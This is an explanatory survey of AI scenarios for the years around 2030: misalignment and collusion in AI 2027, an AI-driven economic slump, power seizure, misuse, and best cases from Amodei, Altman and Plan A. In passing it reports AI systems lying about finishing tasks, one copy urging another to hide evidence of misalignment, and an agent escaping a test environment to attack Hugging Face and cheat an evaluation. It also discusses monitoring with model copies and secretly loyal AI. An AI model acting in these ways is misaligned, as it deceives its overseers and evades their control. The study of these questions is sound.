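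A commenter who expects something very like *AI 2027* to happen objected to Barak's idea of an adversary. The commenter argued that an AI told to maximise profits might take power from its owners to make more money, a failure closely related to its task. In the commenter's view, an AI can become an adversary whenever its goals differ even slightly from its owners', working against them would help it, and no trained restraint such as honesty prevents it. Current systems already do this in small ways, for example by lying about having finished a task, but they do little harm because they have little power. A company can tolerate an employee who occasionally puts their own career ahead of the company's interests, but it would be far more careful if copies of that employee were about to run its whole research department.

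Barak replied that monitoring depends on whether models collude. Companies let copies of the same model monitor each other, although a professor would not ask one twin to supervise the other's exam. He argued that this monitoring works because each copy does the job its own instructions assign. Another commenter pointed to reported incidents in which an AI had tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misalignment. Barak was encouraged that people had detected these incidents, and he saw no sign of widespread collusion. But the detected incidents cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

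Barak would worry much more if models showed the same long-term goals whatever role they were in, or if companies replaced many separate copies with a single AI that knows everything and that everyone talks to. *AI 2027* describes something close to both. Staff speak of Agent-4 as one collective, and the copies of Agent-5 share a memory. So part of the disagreement is about how companies will deploy AI, which they can still decide.

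Honest monitors would not be enough, though. In the story, Agent-3 does not collude with Agent-4, and the safety team sees Agent-3's findings. The committee carries on because the evidence is inconclusive and stopping could let China win. Barak expects warning signs if the world is heading towards such a future, but they would help only if people acted on them without waiting for proof.

Barak also accepts that bounded misalignment could do great damage, especially once AI systems help to build their successors. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink over time, since it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. After ten generations, it would be about six times as bad if each generation had 1.2 times the misalignment of the last, but only about a tenth as bad if each had 0.8 times as much. Barak believes that developers can make it shrink with enough effort, but says this remains to be seen.

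### An economic slump caused by AI that works

In *AI 2027* the economy booms almost to the end, but in another worst case it collapses because AI does what its owners ask. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is an imaginary memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published the memo on 22 February 2026 and described it as a scenario, not a prediction.

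The scenario starts with the coding agents of late 2025. Companies realise that they could build much of their software themselves, so they demand lower prices from their suppliers. The suppliers lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, which hurts the suppliers again because they charge per user. A customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences. Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for people compare every price and don't default to familiar apps. Delivery services, insurers and card companies lose the income they earned from customers who didn't bother to switch.

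Many of the office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and so many others start driving that pay falls for existing drivers too. Spending drops sharply because, by Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending. Companies that now sell less try to protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs.

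The slump then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans from private lenders, and life insurers have invested households' savings in many of those loans. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 investors are worried about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit may now earn less than when they took out their loans. Tax revenue falls just as more people need help, and politicians cannot agree on what to do.

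The memo's central claim is that this loop has "no natural brake". Ordinary recessions help bring about their own recovery. For example, a glut of buildings leads to less construction and lower interest rates, which eventually encourage builders to start again. In the memo's scenario, spending on AI keeps rising during the slump because it replaces wages. In its example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which reduces its total costs from $105 million to $90 million.

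That example also helps show what is wrong with the claim. Of the $30 million in wages the workers lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Demand falls only if the people who gain this money spend and invest less of it than the workers spent. If the workers spent 90% of those wages ($27 million) and the AI suppliers spend all of their $15 million on chips, electricity and buildings, the other $15 million has to produce $12 million of spending or investment to keep demand level. If it produces only $6 million, demand falls by $6 million.

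A lasting slump would therefore happen only if the winners saved much more than anyone wanted to invest, and governments and central banks failed to make up the difference. That could happen, but it does not follow from job losses alone. The memo popularised the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, but companies would soon stop producing things that nobody bought. Citrini's scenario also has the economy shrinking by mid-2027, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that the output is still there.

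Citrini Research's readers raised other objections. One pointed out that if AI makes services much cheaper, people can buy more with a smaller income. This would reduce the harm, except for people with mortgages, whose debts stay the same when wages and prices fall. Another thought that taxing capital and giving the money to workers would solve the problem. In Citrini's memo, however, the government considers such plans but moves too slowly. A third reader attributed the disagreement to how fast the changes would happen, since people could adapt much more easily over 30 years than over three.

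### How markets and economists reacted

The S&P 500 fell by about 1% on Monday 23 February, the day after the memo was published. According to The Edge Singapore, DoorDash and American Express, which the memo had named as losers, dropped more than 6.5%. Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, described a wider sell-off of companies that AI might disrupt. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

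The scenario was only one reason share prices fell. IBM's shares fell 13%, their worst day in 25 years, but Anthropic had just announced that its coding tool could help to modernise COBOL, a programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reports that investors were also worried about changes to US tariffs. The fall in share prices suggests that traders found the scenario plausible enough to reduce their risk, or expected other traders to, but it is weak evidence about whether unemployment will reach 10%.

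Economic commentators were mostly cautious or critical. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) stressed that nobody yet knew whether AI would put well-paid professionals out of work or make them more productive, and so better paid. Lichtenberg (2026), in the magazine *Fortune*, called the memo highly speculative and reported a rebuttal from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, which argued that Citrini had misunderstood basic economics. According to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, the firm noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, which did not suggest that the profession was collapsing.

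The job figures are good evidence that the slump had not begun, but Citrini agreed, ending its memo with a reminder that it was still February 2026 and the feedback loops had not started. Current job advertisements cannot show whether the loop would run once AI could replace most office workers. The objection about where the money goes is stronger because it would still apply then.

Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* copied the memo's format and kept its premise of rapidly improving AI, but concluded that the economy would thrive. A later working paper, *Modeling ghost GDP*, estimated the losses that could spread through household debt, company loans, shares, pensions, insurance and public finances in four scenarios. The total at risk ranged from $15–18 trillion in the mildest, which has no net job losses, to $62–72 trillion in the most severe. These figures show how much might be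 lost if AI displaced workers on an assumed scale.

### Seizure of power by a few people

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids extinction but leaves a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of superintelligence. *AI 2027* treats it as plausible that the committee hands control back to democratic institutions, and also that it keeps control permanently. Rodriguez and Cox describe the story's two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which is a little too definite about the second.

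Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and may fail if enough of them refuse. AI could do their jobs. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government ordered it to target political opponents. *AI 2027* describes armies of drones and robots, which would make the loyalty of human soldiers much less important.

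The plotters would first need the AI to obey them. A few executives and security staff might secretly train it to be loyal to them, and then have it build the same loyalty into its successors. Or a president or chief executive might openly claim the right to command it. A chief executive whom the AI already obeyed could then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, perhaps without breaking any law. The group could then stage a military coup, or win power through alliances and elections by using better political advice than anyone else has. Once in charge, the group would no longer depend on human supporters who might turn against it.

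All this depends on a small group gaining control of the AI before anyone able to stop them finds out. That is difficult in the slowdown ending because the models think in English, which makes hidden loyalties easier to spot, and every committee member can read the records of how the others use them. Plotters also fear that their allies will betray them. The authors suggest training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or secret changes to future models. A company that can make an AI loyal to a person can probably make it loyal to a constitution.

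Barak agrees that AI systems should have good character, but thinks relying on it is a mistake. An AI working on classified material may see too little of the outside world to recognise a power grab, and armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules. He also does not want AI systems to decide when to leak state secrets. He would rather give legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens powerful AI of their own. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards to protect secrets.

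An overseer needs the power to act as well as good information. According to Barak, the US legislature and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. If this continues, they might learn of an abuse only after the government has made it hard to reverse.

Power might also concentrate more slowly through wealth. If AI removed most of the value of human labour, the owners of AI could become a permanent upper class. Barak doubts that a democracy would tolerate this, because voters from both American parties already distrust AI and would demand action if it made them poorer. A commenter replied that governments often ignore what most voters want, and that a company with far better AI than anyone else could study every member of Congress and draft bills to suit each of them. Barak still thought politicians would find it much harder to defy voters over something that affected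 their daily lives. His argument is more convincing if the losses are sudden and obvious than if they build up slowly while the owners of AI gain political influence.

Power could also shift between countries. Barak fears a world dominated by an authoritarian China, which already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government in 2030, and most countries join a world government under obvious US control. AI 2027 presents this as part of its more hopeful ending, but Chinese leaders would surely consider it one of the worst outcomes.

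### Large-scale misuse

Criminals or terrorists could use AI to cause harm even if it has no goals of its own. Hospitals and city governments, for example, are already vulnerable to cyberattacks. Software companies put less effort into security than into new features, partly because the losses from an attack often fall on others, and hospitals and city governments cannot afford enough staff to install every fix. An AI that is good at finding flaws could let attackers strike many such organisations at once, before they could protect themselves.

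Barak nevertheless expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. If programming becomes almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI could eventually prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. Even a small charity could use AI to install fixes and watch its network day and night. Barak also argues that if intelligence depends on compute, and law-abiding organisations have far more of it, they can anticipate many of the attackers' moves.

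This may be right in the long run, but a few years could still be dangerous because attackers may adopt AI before defenders do, as Barak acknowledges. Suppose attackers take 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital takes 45 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to 25, the hospital is exposed for 24 days. It is safe only if it can install the fix within a day. The worst case therefore depends on both how quickly poorly funded organisations adopt new defences and what the best defensive AI can do.

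To make biological weapons, attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, and they have to avoid detection while they work. Barak thinks lack of knowledge may be more of an obstacle here than for chemical or nuclear weapons, so AI advice could make more difference. He is less sure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but openly available models keep improving, so he sees refusals mainly as a way to delay misuse. Governments and companies could use the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures would also help against natural pandemics.

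### Which worst cases need superintelligence, and which could happen together

The worst cases differ greatly in how much they require of AI.

| Worst case | AI it requires | What people fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the race ending | Misaligned superintelligence | Stop on inconclusive evidence |
| Citrini's slump | Agents that outperform most office workers | Keep up household incomes |
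| Military coup | AI that can run a robot army | Prevent secret or unlimited control of the AI |
| Gradual slide into authoritarian rule | Today's systems, used widely | Update laws and oversight |
| Major cyberattack | Today's systems, or slightly better | Fix flaws quickly |
| Biological attack | Uncertain | Control materials and prepare defences |

Today's AI might be enough for the early steps of Citrini's slump, such as cheaper software and harder bargaining over prices. But by 2028 in the memo, AI agents are completing research projects that last many weeks, and the best are substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. The slump requires agents that capable, because if AI still did badly at some kinds of office work, as it did in Epoch AI's tests in late 2026, displaced workers could move into those.

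The Citrini slump and the race ending of *AI 2027* cannot both happen as written, because the first has a deep recession in the United States in 2028 and the second has an extraordinary boom. People lose their jobs in both, but in *AI 2027* tax revenue soars and politicians advised by superhuman AI spend generously on the unemployed, while in the Citrini scenario politicians run short of money and argue. The economic outcome depends at least as much on how governments respond as on what AI can do.

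Milder versions of several worst cases could easily occur together and make one another worse. In Barak's example of a hot mess, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Companies then build fewer data centres, compute runs short, and only the richest customers can buy the best AI. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so that only AI companies and national security agencies can use them. China starts its own secret programme. Each country fears what the other may be hiding, and eventually one of them thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

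This story has so many steps that the exact sequence is very unlikely. Barak's guess that a bad outcome would probably be a hot mess is easier to accept, but partly because the term covers almost any disaster with more than one cause, and most disasters have several. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

Measures against one worst case can make another more likely. Keeping advanced AI away from the public makes misuse harder, but it gives the few people who still have access more power over everyone else. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, merging the American companies gives OpenBrain the lead it needs to work on safety, but it also puts half the world's AI compute under one committee. Making AI widely available would help prevent a seizure of power, but it would give attackers better tools.

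## The best cases described for the years around 2030

A good outcome has to avoid all of these dangers at once. Some writers assume that people will manage this, and describe what life could be like afterwards. Their best cases are hopeful predictions, which are wrong if AI never delivers the benefits. Other writers recommend a course of action and work out where it would lead. Their recommendations can be sound even if nobody follows them, as long as they would lead where the writers claim.

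### How a century of biology could fit into a decade

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about a world in which everything goes right with AI. He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory experiments through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

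He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, and described the five to ten years that would follow. Even if it arrived that early, most of the benefits would come between about 2031 and 2036, so people in 2030 would see only the first of them.

Amodei estimates that scientists make about one major discovery in biology a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. They are often tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the current rate, they would make 50 to 100 major discoveries in five to ten years instead of 50 to 100 years.

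He argues that talent is the bottleneck because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, sometimes with little money, and because many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Hindsight may make this evidence look stronger than it is. In the 1990s, biologists could have studied countless other curiosities in bacteria, and nobody could tell which would matter. Millions of AI researchers could look into all of them, but they would still need laboratories.

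Laboratory work is also why Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. Suppose a cure takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting eight months, and scientists need sixteen months after each round to work out what to do next. The project takes ten years. If AI reduced the thinking time to nothing, the experiments would still take 40 months, so the project would be only three times as fast. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to run about three times as many projects at once or reduce the number of rounds needed.

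Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. Researchers need a very large trial to detect a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, testing a drug with twice the effect takes a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs could win approval in about a year.

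Amodei's list of likely results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, curing most mental illness, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says the list has no rigorous method behind it, and some items go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling about 2% a year. At that rate they would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, so AI would have to achieve more than a century of progress at the current rate to reach 95%. The case for longer lives is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century mainly because fewer children died, so that trend is little guide to whether adults can live to 150. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take different methods, and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

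### Where Amodei is less hopeful

Amodei thinks once intelligence is plentiful, other factors will limit progress. Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits in time.

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease because economies depend so heavily on human decisions, and corruption can ruin a good plan. His dream scenario for developing countries is growth of 20% a year. At that rate, and with a stable population, income per head of $2,000, roughly the level in sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. He says such growth would not happen by default.

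He is least confident about peace and democracy. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. Unlike its benefits for health, which come mostly from the technology itself, AI's benefits for freedom depend on which side wins. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, then offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition.

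The essay also doesn't make clear why AI would stay near the level of human geniuses for a decade. If those systems spent their first year building something far more capable, the world would face superintelligence long before they had cured cancer.

Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel. He now thinks that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and that AI might soon build its successors without human help. He does not retract any of the benefits he described earlier, but he now says they depend on people first dealing with terrorists, would-be dictators, severe economic disruption and AI systems that pursue their own goals. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

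Amodei also acknowledges that some of the harm would come from AI's success. AI that causes economic growth of 10–20% a year could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but AI would also be good at many of the new jobs that office workers might move to. Personal fortunes could reach trillions of dollars, and ordinary people would lose political influence if the economy no longer needed their work. Even if all these problems were solved, people might become addicted to AI companions or let AI tell them what to do all day. His 2024 essay described a world that had already got through these troubles, so it is best to read the two essays as one argument, with the dangers first.

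Amodei has a financial interest in people believing that AI will bring enormous benefits. He names AI companies among the possible threats to democracy, which is some evidence of candour, but he also concludes that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is untenable. He instead proposes denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries and using the lead this gives democracies to build AI more carefully.

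### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that take-off had already begun and would feel manageable to the people living through it. The singularity usually means a point at which machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, and robots that could do real tasks to arrive in 2027. He expected one person to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020. During the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become abundant, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

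Altman expects several processes to reinforce themselves. AI speeds up AI research, profits from AI pay for more data centres, and robots will eventually build other robots. If people built the first million robots, and the robots then doubled their number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He also expects the world to become rich enough to try new policies.

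Altman argues that all this will be gentle because exponential growth always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. That is true of the curve, but people also need time to react. Suppose AI's abilities double every year and a new law takes three years to pass. By the time the law comes into force, AI is eight times as capable as when drafting began. If the doubling time falls to six months, it is 64 times as capable. If progress keeps accelerating, as Altman expects, laws would fall further behind even if the curve stayed smooth.

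For a good outcome, Altman suggests first solving alignment, which means making sure AI acts on what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He does not explain how to solve alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure people even though things would not turn out fine by default.

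In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived and would be hugely positive. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. An analyst interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also criticized Altman's version of the singularity because, if it can arrive while daily life still seems normal, almost any new ability can count as a sign of it.

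### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026 as a recommendation. Several of its six authors also worked on *AI 2027*. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices and that every other country behaves as the authors think it really would.

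The story depends on a deal between the United States and China. AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the new president offers China joint regulation. China accepts because it shares many of the same fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Each country declares its computing power. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the whole world then stops training new models while the negotiators agree on rules.

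When training resumes, companies have to reveal how they build their models, though customers' conversations stay private. They do not publish the models themselves, because terrorists could misuse them and a secret project could use them to catch up. In the scenario's default course, AI takes only two months to go from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence.

In the early 2030s the two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. They pause in the middle of the decade, when AI has reached roughly the level of the best human experts, and put billions of copies to work on alignment. Because nobody assumes these systems are trustworthy, companies run them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI from rival companies and countries monitors them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Around 2040,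 once researchers are sure the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. If researchers haven't solved alignment by then, the pause continues.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" also appears in Plan A. He assumes that AI will stay near that level long enough to transform medicine, whereas Plan A argues that only an international agreement could keep it there.

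### How each country would check on the other

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records would help trace the rest. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that its authors estimate governments could find 98.5% of them. Each country would then inspect the other's data centres, using monitoring devices that would take another year or two to develop. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

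If one secret project had all of the missing 1.5% of chips, the monitored data centres would still have about 65 times as many. Such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, according to the paper's calculations. However, it could use any published advance that did not require many chips, so this estimate depends on how much of AI progress comes from computing power rather than ideas.

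The risk from hidden chips is one reason Plan A does not last fifty years. Treaties also tend to break down. The nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, until the last one expired in 2026. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous model, and inspectors would find that much harder to detect.

The plan also covers what happens if the deal collapses. Because the countries keep building data centres, a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and so go even faster. China therefore puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each country can quickly move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would rather destroy them than let them be taken. The arrangement works only if each government believes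 the other would carry it out.

### What the public would gain before 2040

Even during the slowdown, change would feel extremely fast to most people. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. Researchers cure various diseases, including cancer by about 2035, and robots build new homes. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

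Most people in the scenario live on a citizen's dividend instead of wages. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years. If the economy doubled each year, output would only quadruple, so the dividend's share of it would have to grow about sixteenfold. The American public would get the money only if politicians chose to distribute it. In the scenario, trustworthy AI forecasters persuade voters and politicians to support such policies. But governments would first have to sign the deal that gives researchers time to make AI trustworthy, without those forecasters' advice.

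Many readers found the growth figures hard to believe. Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the figures are too optimistic but the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. That is true of the plan as a way to avoid losing control of AI, but slower growth would make it harder to sell to voters who had lost their jobs and were waiting for the dividend.

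### Objections to Plan A

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario extremely implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz agrees that people who expect no superintelligence soon should reject the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure who is right. He suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. This compromise would be sensible if the danger were visible in time, but Kokotajlo's main worry is that a misaligned AI would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop. Mass unemployment might come only after that point, or not at all.

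Others think the plan would do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. The writer Ramez Naam calls it a recipe for authoritarianism and says it violates the spirit of American rights to free speech and privacy. The plan is meant to limit government power by making research public and letting companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Mowshowitz objects that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. Still, governments that license every buyer of advanced chips would gain a power they might not give up. Inspectors from a rival country could stop either government from cheating the other, but not from using the controls against its own citizens.

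Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the opposite complaint. He praises Plan A as a vision but expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, so he would rather shut down the development of more capable AI. The authors sympathise, and say people should prefer a shutdown if they think the deal would be stable and more capable AI would add little to safety research. But they guess that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade and start another race. They don't claim Plan A is safe either, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%.

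It is also unclear whether any government would adopt Plan A. Some critics doubt that China would accept a deal that keeps it behind, or that Canadian voters would welcome Chinese data centres put in their country because the United States could easily invade it. A reader of AI Futures Project asked why an American government that feared the AI companies would not simply take them over. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, though Lawfare reports that he has since revised the estimate. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

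Amodei called a slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Plan A largely tries to provide a way to do so, so much of the disagreement is about whether inspectors could keep track of the chips. Plan A expects China to agree because it is behind, so the export controls Amodei wants, which are meant to keep China behind, might even help.

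### What every best case assumes

All three best cases assume that AI does what people intend, that most people share in the gains, and that institutions keep up.

| Assumption | Amodei | Altman | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does what people intend | Better training and limited regulation | A problem to solve first, with no method given | Years of research on closely guarded AI |
| Most people share in the gains | Taxes, philanthropy and aid to poor countries | Cheap and widely available AI | A citizen's dividend |
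| Institutions keep up | A lead for democracies | Society adapts as it goes | A slower pace, and AI advisers |

A best case needs all three, and failing at one may be enough for a bad outcome. If the three had chances of 90%, 70% and 60% and were independent, the chance of achieving them all would be only 38%. In practice they affect one another, so succeeding or failing at one makes the same result more likely for the others. Trustworthy AI could help a government run a fair tax system, and a government that acted quickly could stop companies from releasing untrustworthy AI.

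### Why detailed good futures are rare

Some scenarios describe milder good futures, such as the British government's Augmented Growth, but few describe a good path all the way to superintelligence. Alexander complains that people cannot even picture success. Soares expects Plan A to fail but calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

Part of the reason is that a good future is harder to write. A disaster scenario needs only one failure that nobody repairs, while a success scenario has to deal with every failure readers can think of. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was hard to write for the same reason. Readers also agree more readily about which futures are disasters than about which are successes. For example, a world in which 8% of people work could appeal to some readers and horrify others.

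Amodei gives different reasons for having written so little about the benefits. He thinks that market forces will deliver many of them anyway, while effort can change the risks. He also worries that the head of an AI company who praises AI will sound like a propagandist or a prophet leading people to salvation. He adds that detailed accounts of radical futures often read like science fiction, which puts off most readers.

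In *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026), an online discussion of Plan A, one participant made much the same complaint and wondered who such a strange document was for. Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff would read it and might turn to it once their employers wanted a comprehensive plan. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo also meant it as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or scrapping safety rules, anyone can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

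### Is a delay good for people who need AI sooner?

Alexander tells people who want the benefits of AI quickly that Plan A would bring them sooner than most of its critics expect them. The plan delays superintelligence until 2040, but from the mid-2030s it allows AI at the level of the best experts, which he thinks is enough to cure cancer. He admits that this was lucky, since the rest of the team was mainly trying to work out how to keep people alive.

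An unrestrained race that went well might still save up to 180 million more lives than Plan A, by bringing the same cures three years earlier. Counting only the lives of existing people, Plan A would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 2.25 percentage points to justify the delay, three times the reduction that a one-year delay would require. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so by his estimate Plan A easily meets that threshold. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% would reject Plan A, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

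These are averages, and a delay affects some people more than others. A patient who will die in 2033 without a new treatment gains nothing from a cure in 2035. A race with only a 40% chance of going well and producing the cure in 2032 would give that patient a 40% chance of survival. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for the cure and has far more to lose if the race goes badly.

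## How formal scenario planning builds and uses a set of futures

Plan A and *AI 2027* each follow one line of events closely, with at most a fork towards the end. Professional scenario planners describe several futures more briefly, treat none of them as the expected one, and ask how the same plan would turn out in each. Governments and international organisations now do this for AI, using methods that come largely from an oil company's work in the 1970s.

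### From nuclear war to oil prices

The strategist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked closely with the air force. He wanted to make officials think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. In the late 1960s planners at Shell wondered whether the technique could help a company. Shell's existing plans covered six years, which was too short for many oil projects, and were based on the assumption that the world would carry on much as before. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Ted Newland and Henk Alkema sent the first oil-price scenarios to Shell's senior executives by mid-1971. The economist Pierre Wack joined the planning team around then.

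In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that Shell's early attempts were not much use. Planners for its French company built four scenarios by combining the possible outcomes of two uncertainties, whether France would open its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful. Managers already knew that both were uncertain, and the scenarios pointed to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range of futures, each consistent, but top managers still could not base any decision on it.

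Wack's team then looked for things that were less uncertain than they seemed. Wack called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will feel the effects within days. Iran's oil policy turned out to depend on a predetermined element. In every scenario, Iran's reserves would soon start to run down compared with its production, so the country would eventually gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. When prices soared in 1973, Shell's managers had prepared for such a crisis, although they had not known when it would come. In AI, the data centres already under construction are a similar element. Companies can count on most of that computing power, although what they will manage to do with it is uncertain.

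Wack thought forecasts worked well until the world changed, which was when managers needed them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. A set of scenarios would not have predicted whether the economy would grow or shrink, but it might have led a company to ask beforehand whether it could survive a recession.

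### The eight stages of intuitive logics

The approach developed into a method called intuitive logics, which *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* describes as the predominant one. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide it into eight stages in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*. For example, a city council might want to know how many office staff it will need.

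1. The team agrees on the question and the date, here the council's staffing in 2030.
2. Members list the forces that could affect the answer, first alone and then together. They might write down the price of AI agents, court rulings on automated decisions, and union agreements. A typical exercise produces more than 200.
3. They group related forces into clusters and name each one. Prices and reliability might go under "what AI can do cheaply", and rulings and agreements under "what people will let AI do".
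4. For each cluster, they describe two extreme but plausible outcomes.
5. They place the clusters on a chart of impact against uncertainty, and pick the two that combine the most of both.
6. They define the extreme outcomes of those two clusters, which gives four combinations.
7. They list the main features of each combination.
8. Small groups turn the four lists into stories, with events in order and a reason for each.

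The council can then check its staffing plan against all four stories. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a similar grid for 2030, based on the pace of AI progress and how many workers have the skills to use AI.

| | Few workers ready | Most workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential progress | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| Gradual progress | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

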